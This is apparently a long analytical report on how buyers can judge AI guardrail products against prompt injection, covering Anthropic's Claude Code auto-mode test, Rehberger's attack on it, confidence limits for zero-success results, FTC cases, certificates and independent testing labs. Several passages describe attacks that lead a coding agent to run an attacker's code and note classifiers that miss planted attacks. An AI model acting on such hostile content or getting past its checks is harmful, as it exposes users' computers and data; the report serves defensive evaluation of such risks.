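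A buyer can make even a static test more informative by writing the attacks after the vendor has delivered the product and keeping them secret. The vendor can't prepare for prompts it has never seen, so a good score becomes harder for a weak vendor to get. The buyer still has to write attacks that are worth stopping, and would have to use the same set for every bidder on a contract.

### Claude Code: none of 720, then ten of 15

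A test with secret attacks produced a striking figure in 2026 for Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's computer. The agent used to ask the user to approve each risky action. In "auto mode", a classifier decides instead, and software also scans what the agent reads for planted instructions. These checks do the same job as a guardrail product, though Anthropic doesn't sell them separately.

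Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a prompt injection test that the company commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm wrote 72 scenarios, which it kept from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of OpenAI's own coding tool.

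On 26 August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi, 2026), reported success rates of 60% to 80% for an attack on one of those models in the same mode. The user had asked only for a summary of a web page, but the attacker's code ran on the user's computer. Rehberger ran three variants of the attack five times each. *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they succeeded three, three and four times, or in ten of 15 runs. Two weeks earlier, another researcher had described an unrelated attack that worked in six of ten runs.

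Fifteen runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 88%, or from about 15% to 95% for a single variant with three successes in five. Even the low ends of these ranges are far above zero. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes Rehberger as calling the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". The rates are for a finished attack, so they leave out the work of finding it and any ideas that failed.

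The two results are compatible. Trajectory Labs had refined its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison, so none of the tested models faced attacks designed for it. Rehberger, by contrast, set out to beat this model in this mode. Anthropic disclosed that Trajectory Labs had refined its attacks on the older model. It also wrote that the outside firm's browser connection lacked some of the usual safeguards, and that auto mode reduces risk without eliminating it.

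An accuracy figure also depends on what the vendor counts as an attack. The software developer Willison (2026) first treated Rehberger's result as a prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic one, because the model never followed instructions from the website. The attacker had arranged the files so that a reasonable step by the agent had a harmful effect. Under a strict definition of prompt injection, Anthropic's figure doesn't cover this attack. The user's computer runs the attacker's code whether or not the attack meets that definition, but few buyers would think to ask about the distinction.

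In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. An attack success rate counts each of these runs as one successful attack, without showing that the guardrail also blocked Claude's attempt to stop the program.

Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which replied that auto mode was working as designed. By Rehberger's account, the company described it as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and no guarantee of security, and said the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and the network. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley considers this answer honest but objects to the marketing. On that view, Anthropic should never have presented the zero as a property of the product. In early September, Anthropic narrowed what auto mode approves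 without asking, though it didn't claim in the release notes that the change would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

Enthusiasm at launch led to claims that the test did not support. Willison quotes a comment on Twitter that "we should have called this post 'defeating the lethal trifecta'". The lethal trifecta is Willison's name for an agent that can see private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Willison wanted to believe the claim but was not convinced.

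The announcement also contains less flattering figures. Anthropic paid 1,053 people to do coding work and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command, which they could approve or refuse. They refused 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted artificial attacks in records of coding sessions, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had improved it. The same check therefore had a failure rate of 0%, 7% or 11%, depending on the test, and an advertisement with room for only one figure would probably use the 0%.

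### What zero successes can establish

Suppose each try at an attack independently succeeds with probability p. The chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n failed tries in a row, a tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 720 tries, the limit is 3/720, or about 0.42%. A product that let through one attack in 1,000 would have blocked all 720 tries about half the time.

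Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. The limit would be right for 720 different scenarios run once each, but an attack that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. If the ten runs of each scenario always had the same outcome, the repeats would add no information and the limit would be 3/72, or about 4.2%.

The true figure lies between these. If r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 720/(1 + 9r) independent ones. With r at 0.5, that comes to 131 runs and a limit of 2.3%. Nobody can estimate r from this test, because all the outcomes were the same.

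Running each scenario ten times helps reveal attacks that work often. An attack that works 60% of the time, like two of Rehberger's variants, would fail all ten runs only about once in 10,000 tests, so Trajectory Labs would almost certainly have noticed one among its scenarios. An attack that works 10% of the time would fail all ten runs in about 35% of tests. But repeating scenarios can't reveal an attack that isn't among them. If one in 100 scenarios of this kind could beat auto mode, a random set of 72 would include none of those about 48% of the time (0.99⁷²).

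All of these limits apply only to attacks from the same source, in this case ones that Trajectory Labs had refined on an older model. More runs would not extend the limits to attacks by someone who studies the current model. Rehberger's success rate is more than ten times the most cautious limit of 4.2%, which is not statistically surprising because the attack came from a different source.

The test is also weak evidence about auto mode itself. With the checks switched off, the three Claude models let through an average of 0.09% of the attacks, which matches two successes in 2,160 runs. With auto mode on, there were none. If auto mode had made no difference and the two successes were independent, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both fell in the unprotected runs. Nearly all the resistance in this test came from the models' training, so a buyer who attributed the zero to the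 classifier would be overestimating what it did.

The comparison with OpenAI's model needs similar care. Each scenario ran ten times, so the model's 42 successes came from at least five scenarios, and possibly from only five. In that case, the gap between the two companies would depend on a few attacks. OpenAI had also released a new version of its check by the time Anthropic published.

The result is still good evidence that attacks refined on one Claude model rarely work on its successors, which helps against criminals who reuse old methods. Because the scenarios were secret, Anthropic couldn't have tuned the product to them, so the score was harder to earn than one on a public benchmark. But Anthropic chose the tester and could have kept a bad result to itself. Readers can't know how many companies have paid for such a test and not published the result.

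### False claims and bans on publishing

The law can deter vendors from publishing misleading figures. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and it expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company knew the claim was false, which matters because vendors may be mistaken about their own products.

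Several FTC cases concern AI detection products. In April 2025 the FTC announced a proposed order against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing put the figure at 53% on general text, because the developers had prepared the model only for academic writing. PIGuard's results had a similar cause. Workado's claim may have been roughly right for academic writing, but the company advertised it much more broadly.

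The FTC's 2024 case against IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, comes closer to addressing robustness. The company had said that a photo or video could not fool its system, and the FTC alleged that it lacked evidence for this claim. That year the FTC also accused Evolv, which makes AI-based weapons scanners, of falsely claiming that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless objects. The Evolv settlement allowed some schools to cancel their contracts.

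None of these cases involved a guardrail product, but a vendor that promised to stop every prompt injection would be making the same kind of claim as IntelliVision. In the earlier example, a weak vendor gains 30,000 by passing for a robust one, so a penalty of 100,000 would make that unprofitable only if the chance of having to pay it were above 30%. The law is also a much weaker check on scores that are easy to get than on invented ones, because a vendor that truthfully reports 97% on a named benchmark has evidence for its claim.

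Contracts can keep better evidence from reaching other buyers. Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results without the maker's consent. In the database industry, this is called a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose published tests made Oracle's database look slow. Security companies have used such clauses too. New York's attorney general sued Network Associates, then the owner of McAfee antivirus, over terms against publishing reviews or benchmark results without permission. In 2003 a state court found the wording deceptive and ordered the company to stop using it, but the ruling did not outlaw all such clauses.

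Before signing, buyers can check the contract for a ban on publishing and for any term that excludes the vendor's liability. Shostack regards it as a negative signal when a licence disclaims liability even for flaws the maker knows about, though most customers never find that term in the small print.

A vendor could invite customers to attack its product and publish what they find. A vendor with a robust product would risk little, but one with a weak product could lose its reputation, so the invitation comes closer to meeting Spence's condition than a benchmark score does. It would work less well if vendors don't know how robust their products are, since a vendor that wrongly believed its product was robust would make the same offer.

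## Compliance checklists and certificates in purchasing

A company that can't interpret a vendor's accuracy figure can ask for a certificate instead. Purchasing departments buy much of their software by sending suppliers a security questionnaire, collecting certificates and audit reports, and comparing the answers. This works for anything an auditor can confirm from documents, but documents alone can't show that a guardrail is robust.

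### From questionnaire to contract

Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) examines how companies buy security products and whether they do so in a market for lemons. Its author, the consultant Joseph Hubback, interviewed more than 100 people, about half of them chief information security officers. Of the interviewees, 90% saw a problem with how well security technology works. But when Hubback asked how organisations judge this, nobody referred to a common definition, and almost everyone needed a couple of minutes to think.

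Garrison Technology, a security vendor, paid for Hubback's time, though Hubback kept editorial control. The study recommends that private companies move towards the testing standards of the most secure government bodies. It lists Garrison among the vendors that already serve both groups, so Garrison would gain if readers took the advice. Hubback picked the interviewees for their expertise, so the 90% is not an estimate for buyers in general. Everyone who saw a problem agreed that its cause was economic, but only after Hubback had suggested it. Their accounts of their own purchases are better evidence, though they date from before companies bought guardrail products.

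According to Debate Security, how much a buyer cares about security depends on why it is buying. A company that has just suffered an attack, or seen another company suffer one, compares products by how much they reduce the risk. A company that is launching something new asks only for a minimum level of security and compares products by how easily it can deploy them. A travel company buying a guardrail product for a new AI assistant that can change customers' bookings would be in the second group.

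The travel company starts by writing down its requirements. Private companies mostly list functions and operational needs, while secure government bodies also list security criteria. The travel company wants a product that works with its cloud provider, adds less than a fifth of a second to each reply, keeps logs for a year and protects against prompt injection. It can check the first three itself, but it has no test for protection against prompt injection.

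The buyer then asks its peers for advice. More than half of the security chiefs brought up peer advice without prompting, while 35% brought up certificates or standards. Certificates may therefore influence purchases less than their prominence on vendors' websites suggests. But a peer who has used a guardrail for a year without a known breach has learned almost nothing about its robustness, so the advice is mostly about how easy the product is to install and run.

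The company then draws up a shortlist, mostly by reviewing documents. It asks vendors in a questionnaire whether their products protect against prompt injection, and they all answer yes. Suppose the company awards up to 40 points for features, 30 for price and 30 for security. Every vendor gets all 30 security points, so features and price decide the ranking, and differences in robustness don't affect it. Raising the security maximum to 60 would not change the ranking, because every vendor would get all 60.

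Buyers could test a product themselves, but few do. One technology chief told Debate Security that 80% of organisations don't really investigate whether a security tool works, 19% question the tool and check its logs, and 1% test it fully. These figures were a guess, though some other interviewees broadly agreed with them. About 20% of the security chiefs mentioned penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break in, and only a couple spent significant sums on it, such as more than $10,000 a test. One telecommunications company tested products in its own laboratories and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on each detailed set of tests.

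The last step is the contract, which can specify uptime, support hours and a duty to keep certificates current. A robustness clause would require the buyer and vendor to agree on what kind of attacker to assume and which test to use, and nobody has defined either by this stage. A buyer that insisted on defining them would pay more and launch later than its competitors.

### What the documents require

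The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks prompt injection first, is the document closest to the subject. OWASP (2026) reports more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition within 48 hours. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by the security vendor Invicti, the ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to practitioners' votes and a quarter to a collection of 7,714 incidents. Invicti recommends that compliance teams use the appendix, which matches the ten risks to nine other frameworks.

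OWASP does not certify products against its Top 10 for LLM applications, so no assessor checks or attacks them, and vendors decide for themselves which risks they cover. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, Meiri (2026), who works for Akamai, presents the company's AI firewall by going through the new edition. One of the ten risks is that an attacker learns an assistant's hidden instructions and tools and uses them to plan an attack. Meiri writes that customers "will soon" have a detector for such probing. A buyer who ticks that risk as covered knows that a detector exists or is coming, but not how often attackers get past it.

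Guardrail vendors also support OWASP's work. F5 became a sponsor in September 2026, and Palo Alto Networks says it contributed to the list. Their support doesn't seem to have biased OWASP's advice towards their products, since OWASP tells companies to assume the model will be fooled and to limit the damage.

SOC 2 is a report by an independent accounting firm on a service company's internal controls. The auditor checks things like who can access customers' data, how staff approve changes to the software and how the company responds to incidents. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months. The auditor may look at the results of a penetration test, but the criteria don't require one, and it would usually target the vendor's servers. A vendor could therefore get a clean report even if its guardrail misses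 most prompt injections.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. The auditor checks that the organisation has an AI policy, assigns clear responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects the problems it finds. The certificate is for this management system, not for a product, and the standard doesn't require testing with adaptive attacks. A vendor could set a modest robustness target, measure robustness with a static test, record the result and pass the audit.

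Debate Security found the same weakness in older standards, many of which cover a vendor's methods more than the security of its product. A security chief at a bank said, "if we ask for anything it would be the standard ISO type stuff". One vendor did not know which certificates it had and offered to look them up.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing robustness, but its robustness requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider of such a system is legally responsible for meeting them and may buy a guardrail to help. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use or outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities, and the technical measures must include protection against manipulated inputs "where appropriate". Article 15 doesn't specify a test or how capable the attacker should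 be. Another article requires the provider to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity it has tested, but a provider could do this after running only a static test.

*Article 15*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, divides the duties in that article of the EU AI Act into yes-or-no checks and checks that need judgement. Deciding whether robustness testing is thorough and covers all relevant scenarios needs judgement. One assessor might accept a list of 1,000 known attacks as thorough, while another might insist on tests against an attacker who adapts. For most high-risk uses, the Act lets providers assess themselves.

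None of this binds companies yet. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety law. Systems on sale before the December date are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the international law firm Orrick, cites trouble with technical standards as one reason for the delay.

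One of those standards could eventually require testing against a demanding attack. In May 2026 the European standards body CEN circulated *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems, to support this part of Article 15. Its testing chapter covers adversarial testing, what the attacker is assumed to know, red-team testing and the criteria for passing. The chapter deals with every kind of AI system in about four pages, so it probably leaves a good deal to the assessor. If the final version lets a provider assume an attacker who knows nothing about the defence, a product could pass and still fail against anyone who studies it.

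### Trust seals on websites

A certificate that doesn't measure what buyers care about may be worse than useless, because it can attract the sellers with the most to hide. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found a case of this by comparing websites that had privacy seals with those that did not. Companies such as TRUSTe sold these seals for sites to display to reassure visitors.

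For the comparison, Edelman needed a measure of trustworthiness that neither visitors nor the certifiers had, and took it from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited sites automatically. It gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs a site offered and scanned for spyware. The study covered about half a million of the most popular sites and two seals.

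| Group of sites | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. About 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy ones, so the seal was a reason to trust a site less. The pattern remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when the comparison included only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

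BBBOnLine checked applicants more carefully, and its sites look better in the table. But that result depends on only three untrustworthy sites, when about seven would be expected by chance, and Edelman's statistical tests could not rule out luck. Among sites with downloads or forms, the estimated effect was reversed, though also inconclusively. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence that an easy seal attracted bad sites than that a strict one kept them out.

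TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an early version appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. These figures show that TRUSTe did some checking, but a certifier can reject that share of applicants and still certify a group of sites that is worse than average.

TRUSTe's better defence was that its seal certified how sites handled personal information, while SiteAdvisor measured junk mail and spyware. A site could therefore send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replied that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good practice. A guardrail buyer makes the same mistake by treating a SOC 2 report as a sign that the product stops attacks. The paper discloses that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor stood to gain if people lost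 faith in seals.

Sites would stop paying for a seal if visitors learned that it meant nothing, but Edelman suggests that such a seal can survive because people learn slowly. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and later members could benefit from their reputation. The share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members rose from 1.8% in January 2000 to 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman calculated the 2000 figure by applying recent ratings to old membership lists, which assumes that sites had not changed. If certificates for AI products develop in the same way, a new one such as AIUC-1, which covers AI agents, will look most reliable in its first years.

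Guardrail buyers, like people browsing the web, can see a certificate but not the quality behind it, though as professionals they should be harder to fool. Someone could repeat Edelman's study with guardrails by running the same adaptive attack against products with and without a given certificate.

### When the vendor chooses the evaluator

TRUSTe earned a fee of up to $7,999 a year from each site it certified and nothing from sites it refused. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. From January 2003 onwards, it received 3,416 complaints and decided that none required a member to change anything.

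BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, so charging a fee doesn't by itself make a certifier lenient. It checked applicants more strictly, requiring them to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. These checks were slow and created a backlog. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals when it closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had chosen to join. A strict certifier can therefore lose business to a lenient one, much as a robust product can lose to a weak one.

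Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards, has a similar problem. The vendor writes a security target, which lists what the product protects and against which threats, then chooses and pays a licensed laboratory to check the product against it. The laboratory also tries to attack the product, and must imitate more skilled attackers at higher levels of evaluation. In this respect, the scheme is stricter than SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001.

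Anderson had this scheme in mind when he warned that vendors look for the most lenient evaluator. Laboratories compete for vendors' business, so a vendor can pick the one that asks the fewest questions or finishes soonest. The risk of losing its licence was meant to keep a laboratory honest. Anderson wrote in 2001 that the scheme had not worked satisfactorily in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had been involved in. Disputed cases are more likely than others to have gone wrong, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

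An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of laboratory can matter. Suppose half of all guardrail products are weak, and robust products always pass. A strict laboratory fails 80% of weak products and a lenient one fails 20%. A pass at the strict laboratory raises the chance that a product is robust from 50% to 83%, while a pass at the lenient one raises it only to 56%. If a vendor that fails at the lenient laboratory can try again without telling anyone, and the two results are independent, 96% of weak products will pass within two attempts. A certificate then raises the chance that the product is robust to just 51%.

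A vendor can also influence the result through the security target. If the target says that a guardrail detects a fixed list of attacks, an honest laboratory can confirm this without learning how the product would handle a new attack. The result also depends on the evaluation level. Debate Security notes that the American programme typically evaluates products only at the lowest two of the scheme's seven levels, where the laboratory imitates a fairly unskilled attacker.

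The people Hubback interviewed generally thought that vendors should pay for independent assessments. The vendor would pay once for each assessment and could spread the cost across its customers. If buyers paid, many of them would pay for the same work, and each would have a reason to consider fewer products. Debate Security acknowledges that assessors might lower their standards to attract vendors, and proposes that regulators audit the assessors. Alternatively, a buyers' association could choose the assessor while the vendor still made the single payment.

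### What checklists do well

A certificate can be useful even if it doesn't measure robustness. A guardrail vendor that runs its product in the cloud handles its customers' prompts and replies, which may include medical details or trade secrets. If too many of the vendor's staff can read them, the product creates the kind of leak it was meant to prevent. SOC 2 covers this risk, so a buyer has good reason to ask for the report.

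Checklists also save time. A travel company that starts with 17 products can't test them all, but it can read 17 sets of documents in a few days and drop any vendor that keeps no logs or can't say who has access to its data. The company will also lose some robust products from young companies without certificates. That loss is worth accepting if the company uses the time it saves to test the remaining three or four products by attacking them. According to Debate Security, most buyers skip this testing.

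The best argument for checklists is that some of their items reduce harm when an attacker gets past the filter. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by a firm that sells security testing, turns OWASP's advice on limiting damage into a checklist for companies. Its items are removing tools that an agent doesn't need, giving it no more access than the person using it, requiring human approval for payments and deletions, and capping its spending.

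Citadelo gives the example of a tool that summarises email and so only needs to read it. If the tool can also send email, an attacker who fools the model can send messages from the user's account. Without permission to send, the attacker can't do this, however they word the injection. An auditor can check this permission in the settings in a minute, and few properties of a classifier are as easy to check or as dependable when attackers adapt.

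By Grigg's formula for the value of a security product, the checklist item on such limits can be worth more than a better filter. In the earlier example, the expected annual loss from prompt injection was 20,000. A guardrail that stopped 10% of persistent attacks, with logs that cut the cost of a successful one by 25%, was worth 6,500 a year. Replacing it with a product that stopped 50% would raise the benefit to 12,500. Keeping the weak guardrail but limiting the assistant so that a successful attack cost 70% less would raise it to 20,000 × (0.7 + 0.1 − 0.07), or 14,600.

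But most of these limits are in the buyer's own system, so the guardrail vendor's certificate doesn't provide them. A company can collect every certificate its suppliers have and still let its assistant issue refunds without approval. Limits also make an assistant less useful, and one that can't change bookings does little for the travel company. When an agent needs dangerous powers to do its job, the company depends more on the filter, and the filter's robustness matters most.

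### Buying protection from blame

Some buyers want a certificate even though they know it is weak evidence of robustness. Debate Security found that boards struggle to define how much cyber risk they will accept, so they ask for compliance instead. Leaders who had not suffered a serious attack typically compared their company with its peers and spent enough to keep up. They reasoned that if a breach occurred, they would have met their responsibilities. A bank's security chief said that "regulators will be satisfied if you buy the industry standard products".

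Such a buyer may be rational for reasons beyond the herding that Grigg described. Herding protects a company after a breach, but an auditor can ask questions every year, even without one. Suppose the travel company knows that a certified product leaves it with a 5% annual chance of a breach, and that an uncertified one at the same price would leave it with 3%. A breach would cost it 400,000, so the uncertified product saves it 8,000 a year on average. But without the certificate, its staff and lawyers spend 15,000 a year explaining the choice to auditors and business customers, so the company is 7,000 a year better off with the weaker product.

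The company chooses the weaker product because it doesn't bear its customers' losses. Better information wouldn't change this decision, just as it wouldn't for the managers Anderson described. If a breach would also cost the company's customers 600,000, the more robust product would save 20,000 a year in total, more than the 15,000 spent on explanations.

The AI Act could push buyers further in this direction. Fraunhofer FOKUS puts the maximum fine for breaking Article 15 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Until someone settles how strong an attack a system must withstand, the safest response to the risk of a fine is to document many tests, and static tests are the cheapest to document.

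Regulators could make better use of buyers' desire to avoid blame. If auditors accepted only a recent adaptive test, run by a laboratory the vendor had not chosen and with the attacker's budget stated, even buyers who cared only about avoiding blame would have to ask for one. Among the people Hubback interviewed, 40% of the security chiefs and 25% of the vendors brought up the need for regulation unprompted.

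## Independent laboratory tests of guardrail products

If auditors are to insist on an adaptive test by a laboratory that the vendor didn't choose, someone has to pay for it. Funding the test is difficult because its results are a public good. Any number of companies can use the same result, and it is hard to keep it from those that haven't paid.

Suppose it would cost a laboratory 720,000 to attack 18 guardrail products thoroughly, and that 2,000 companies would each gain 1,000 from the results. The test would be worth 2 million, nearly three times its cost. If the laboratory sold the report at 500, it would need 1,440 customers to cover that cost. But many companies would instead learn from a peer, a reseller or the winner's advertisements which product did best. If only 600 bought the report, the laboratory would lose 420,000 and probably wouldn't run the test again.

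### Who pays the laboratory

A laboratory funded by subscriptions works for buyers, who want accurate results. But to stay in business, it has to withhold those results from non-subscribers, even though sharing them with one more company costs nothing. Small companies are the most likely to go without the results.

A vendor that pays for a private test may be able to withhold a bad result, and if vendors publish only their good scores, the published scores will be good even if the products are not. SE Labs, a British laboratory, states in its guide *public and private testing* that the decision to publish comes before a test starts and that no single vendor can sponsor a comparison with its rivals. This helps, but a vendor could still try its product in a private test first and request a public one only if the product did well.

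Some laboratories, such as SecureIQLab in Texas, pay for a test themselves and then sell vendors the right to advertise the result. SecureIQLab's *Bridging the Security Intelligence Gap* lists four badges that vendors can display, called Leader, Contender, Visionary and Upcomer, and none of these names suggests that a product did poorly.

A laboratory that earns income from badges can still test strictly. SecureIQLab's 2026 comparison of cloud firewalls found a gap of 62 points across 12 vendors, and a wide gap makes the winner's result more useful in advertising. Palo Alto Networks' *SECUREIQLAB REPORT* advertises the company's 99.07% against an average of 64.55%. The greater risk is that a laboratory will avoid any test that every product would fail, because no vendor will pay to advertise a failure. Every guardrail product could easily fail an honest adaptive test, given how poorly the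 12 defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues fared.

A government could pay for the test and publish the results for free, so the tester wouldn't need to please vendors or subscribers. However, an agency with a secure budget loses little if its test attacks go out of date, and vendors can lobby over what it tests.

### SecureIQLab's test plan

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a plan for a public comparison of guardrail products, paid for by the laboratory. It lists 18 products under consideration, including Check Point's Lakera, Google's Model Armor and F5's guardrail, but none from Amazon or Microsoft.

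The test has 32 scenarios. Eight cover attacks in user input, 13 cover model output, and three cover documents the model looks up before answering. The other eight are harmless requests that look suspicious, such as a question about security training material that discusses prompt injection, or a message containing a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card.

Only five of the 24 attack scenarios have prompt injection in their names. Some of the others also involve a hostile prompt, such as an attempt to extract the assistant's hidden instructions, but the list also includes floods of requests, unsafe database commands and invented academic citations. If every scenario counted equally, a product that failed all five injection scenarios and passed the rest would score 79%. SecureIQLab intends to weight the results by risk. The plan doesn't give the weights, but the laboratory promises to disclose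 its scoring criteria in the final report.

The score depends on both blocking and logging. A product earns 100% for an attack it blocks and logs, 75% for one it blocks without a useful log, 25% for one it logs but lets through, and nothing for one it neither blocks nor logs. Suppose product A blocks 90% of attacks and logs none, while product B blocks 60% and logs them all. A scores 67.5% and B scores 70%, although B lets through four times as many attacks. Logs can help limit the damage only if staff read them in time.

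SecureIQLab separately scores how easy the product is to run, in six parts that include installation, integration with other security software, and administration. Auditors could check most of this from settings and documents. A buyer who cares mainly about attacks can ignore this score.

The laboratory tests each product at its vendor's recommended default settings, which is how companies commonly install it. The comparison will therefore reflect both the vendor's technology and its choice of threshold, such as Check Point's strict default. The harmless scenarios should expose an oversensitive product, but the published scale covers only attacks, so it is unclear how false alarms affect a product's score.

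Only some of the attacks adapt to each product. Automated scripts run the same predefined cases against every product, and then a human red team adds its own attacks, which it can change after they fail. But the test plan sets no number of hours or tries per product, so readers won't be able to tell a robust product from one that the testers gave up on early. BriefGlance's *SecureIQLab Automates Security Validation as AI Threat Landscape Accelerates* reports that AI agents on the laboratory's platform generate and adapt scenarios, but the test plan doesn't mention these agents.

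SecureIQLab doesn't say in the plan whether vendors see the attacks beforehand. Vendors could read the name and aim of every scenario about eight weeks before the main testing was due to begin on 18 May, and the laboratory invites anyone who wants more detail to contact it. Once testing starts, a vendor that hosts its own product may also find the attacks in its logs.

Vendors have two weeks to dispute their results, and SecureIQLab retests a product if it finds that the product was set up wrongly. A vendor can also ask to withdraw until the dispute period ends, so it can see its score first. The laboratory accepts such requests only on limited grounds, such as the product not yet being on general sale, and lists the withdrawn product as "Tested, not published".

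### Results due in July 2026

The plan follows a standard from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body. SecureIQLab declares that it will announce the test publicly, disclose who paid for it and any conflicts of interest, and treat all products equally. None of these declarations concerns the strength of the attacks, so a laboratory could comply with a weak test as easily as with a demanding one.

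AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists a start date of 4 April 2026 and a publication date of 20 July. SecureIQLab aimed to have results for Black Hat USA, a security conference in August, but no comparative results for guardrail products seem to be public as of early December. The laboratory does finish such projects, since Softprom's *SecureIQLab 2026 Cloud WAAP Report* (2026) described the laboratory's comparison of 12 web application protection products in mid-August. Disputes with vendors or low vendor participation may explain the delay.

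SecureIQLab has published figures for one product on the list, in a test commissioned by the vendor, F5. On 23 March, F5 (2026) announced that its guardrail had blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks, or 98.36%, and 99.33% of prompt injections. The same announcement reports a second SecureIQLab test, in which the guardrail worked together with F5's web application firewall and blocked 95% of prompt injections. The share that got through was about seven times as high as in the first test. F5's headline used neither injection figure, but a buyer who saw only the 99.33% would expect far fewer failures than one who saw only the 95%.

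SecureIQLab says it has no known conflicts of interest in choosing vendors for the public comparison. But it had worked for F5 shortly before, and may hope to do so again. The final report should mention this beside F5's score.

### NSS Labs and its partners

NSS Labs, another testing company in Texas, has a similar programme for what it calls AI protection systems. According to the announcements collected in NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026), the company released its method on 28 April 2026. The method covers eight areas: prompt injection, data leaks, resilience, accuracy in enforcing policies, agents' tool use, logging, speed, and performance across different models.

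NSS Labs calls its testing adversarial, meaning that vendors don't get full visibility of the test cases in advance. This definition allows vendors to see some of the cases, and it doesn't require the attacks to change in response to the product. The programme includes hundreds of thousands of attack variations, but extra versions of the same trick add little information, because a detector that catches or misses one version will often do the same with thousands of others.

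NSS Labs tests each product only on the features in its public documentation and doesn't plan to name a single winner. Limiting the tests this way is fair to a product that was never meant to inspect tool calls. But a vendor could avoid a poor result by deleting a weak feature from its documentation. The scores would also cover different features, so a product that scored 95% on three might protect a company less than one that scored 90% on six.

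NSS Labs had announced no results for guardrail products by the end of June, and none seem to have followed.

Keysight, a maker of test equipment, is the programme's lead partner and helps to develop and run the tests. NSS Labs (2026) also worked with Amazon Web Services, F5 and Microsoft, which all sell guardrail products, on two white papers published in March. One is a set of questions for buyers. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports the three companies' support for independent, adversarial testing and the white paper's argument that many companies' AI systems fail basic tests of this kind.

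Vendors that help to write the questions can steer them towards features their own products have. Their support also says little about how robust those products are, because a vendor with a weak product can endorse the idea of testing without risk. By Spence's reasoning, a vendor would send a more informative signal if, before anyone attacked its product, it committed to publishing the result. F5 wrote in *Setting the standard* (18 March 2026) that the industry lacked broadly accepted, rigorous standards for judging whether AI security controls work. It announced its 98.36% result five days later.

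NSS Labs' firewall tests show that public testing can lead vendors to fix their products. In November 2025 the lab published results for seven products, with scores from 46.37% to 99.59%. Its testers had got disguised traffic past firewalls from Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet, and it rated both "Caution". Both companies issued fixes within days, which also benefited customers who had never read the report. By 25 November a retest had raised both ratings to "Recommended".

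A quick fix to a guardrail product would be harder to trust than one to a firewall. A firewall vendor can correct how its software handles a particular kind of traffic, but a guardrail vendor may just retrain its classifier on the prompts that beat it. The product could then pass a retest with the same prompts and still be vulnerable to others, so a retest needs new attacks.

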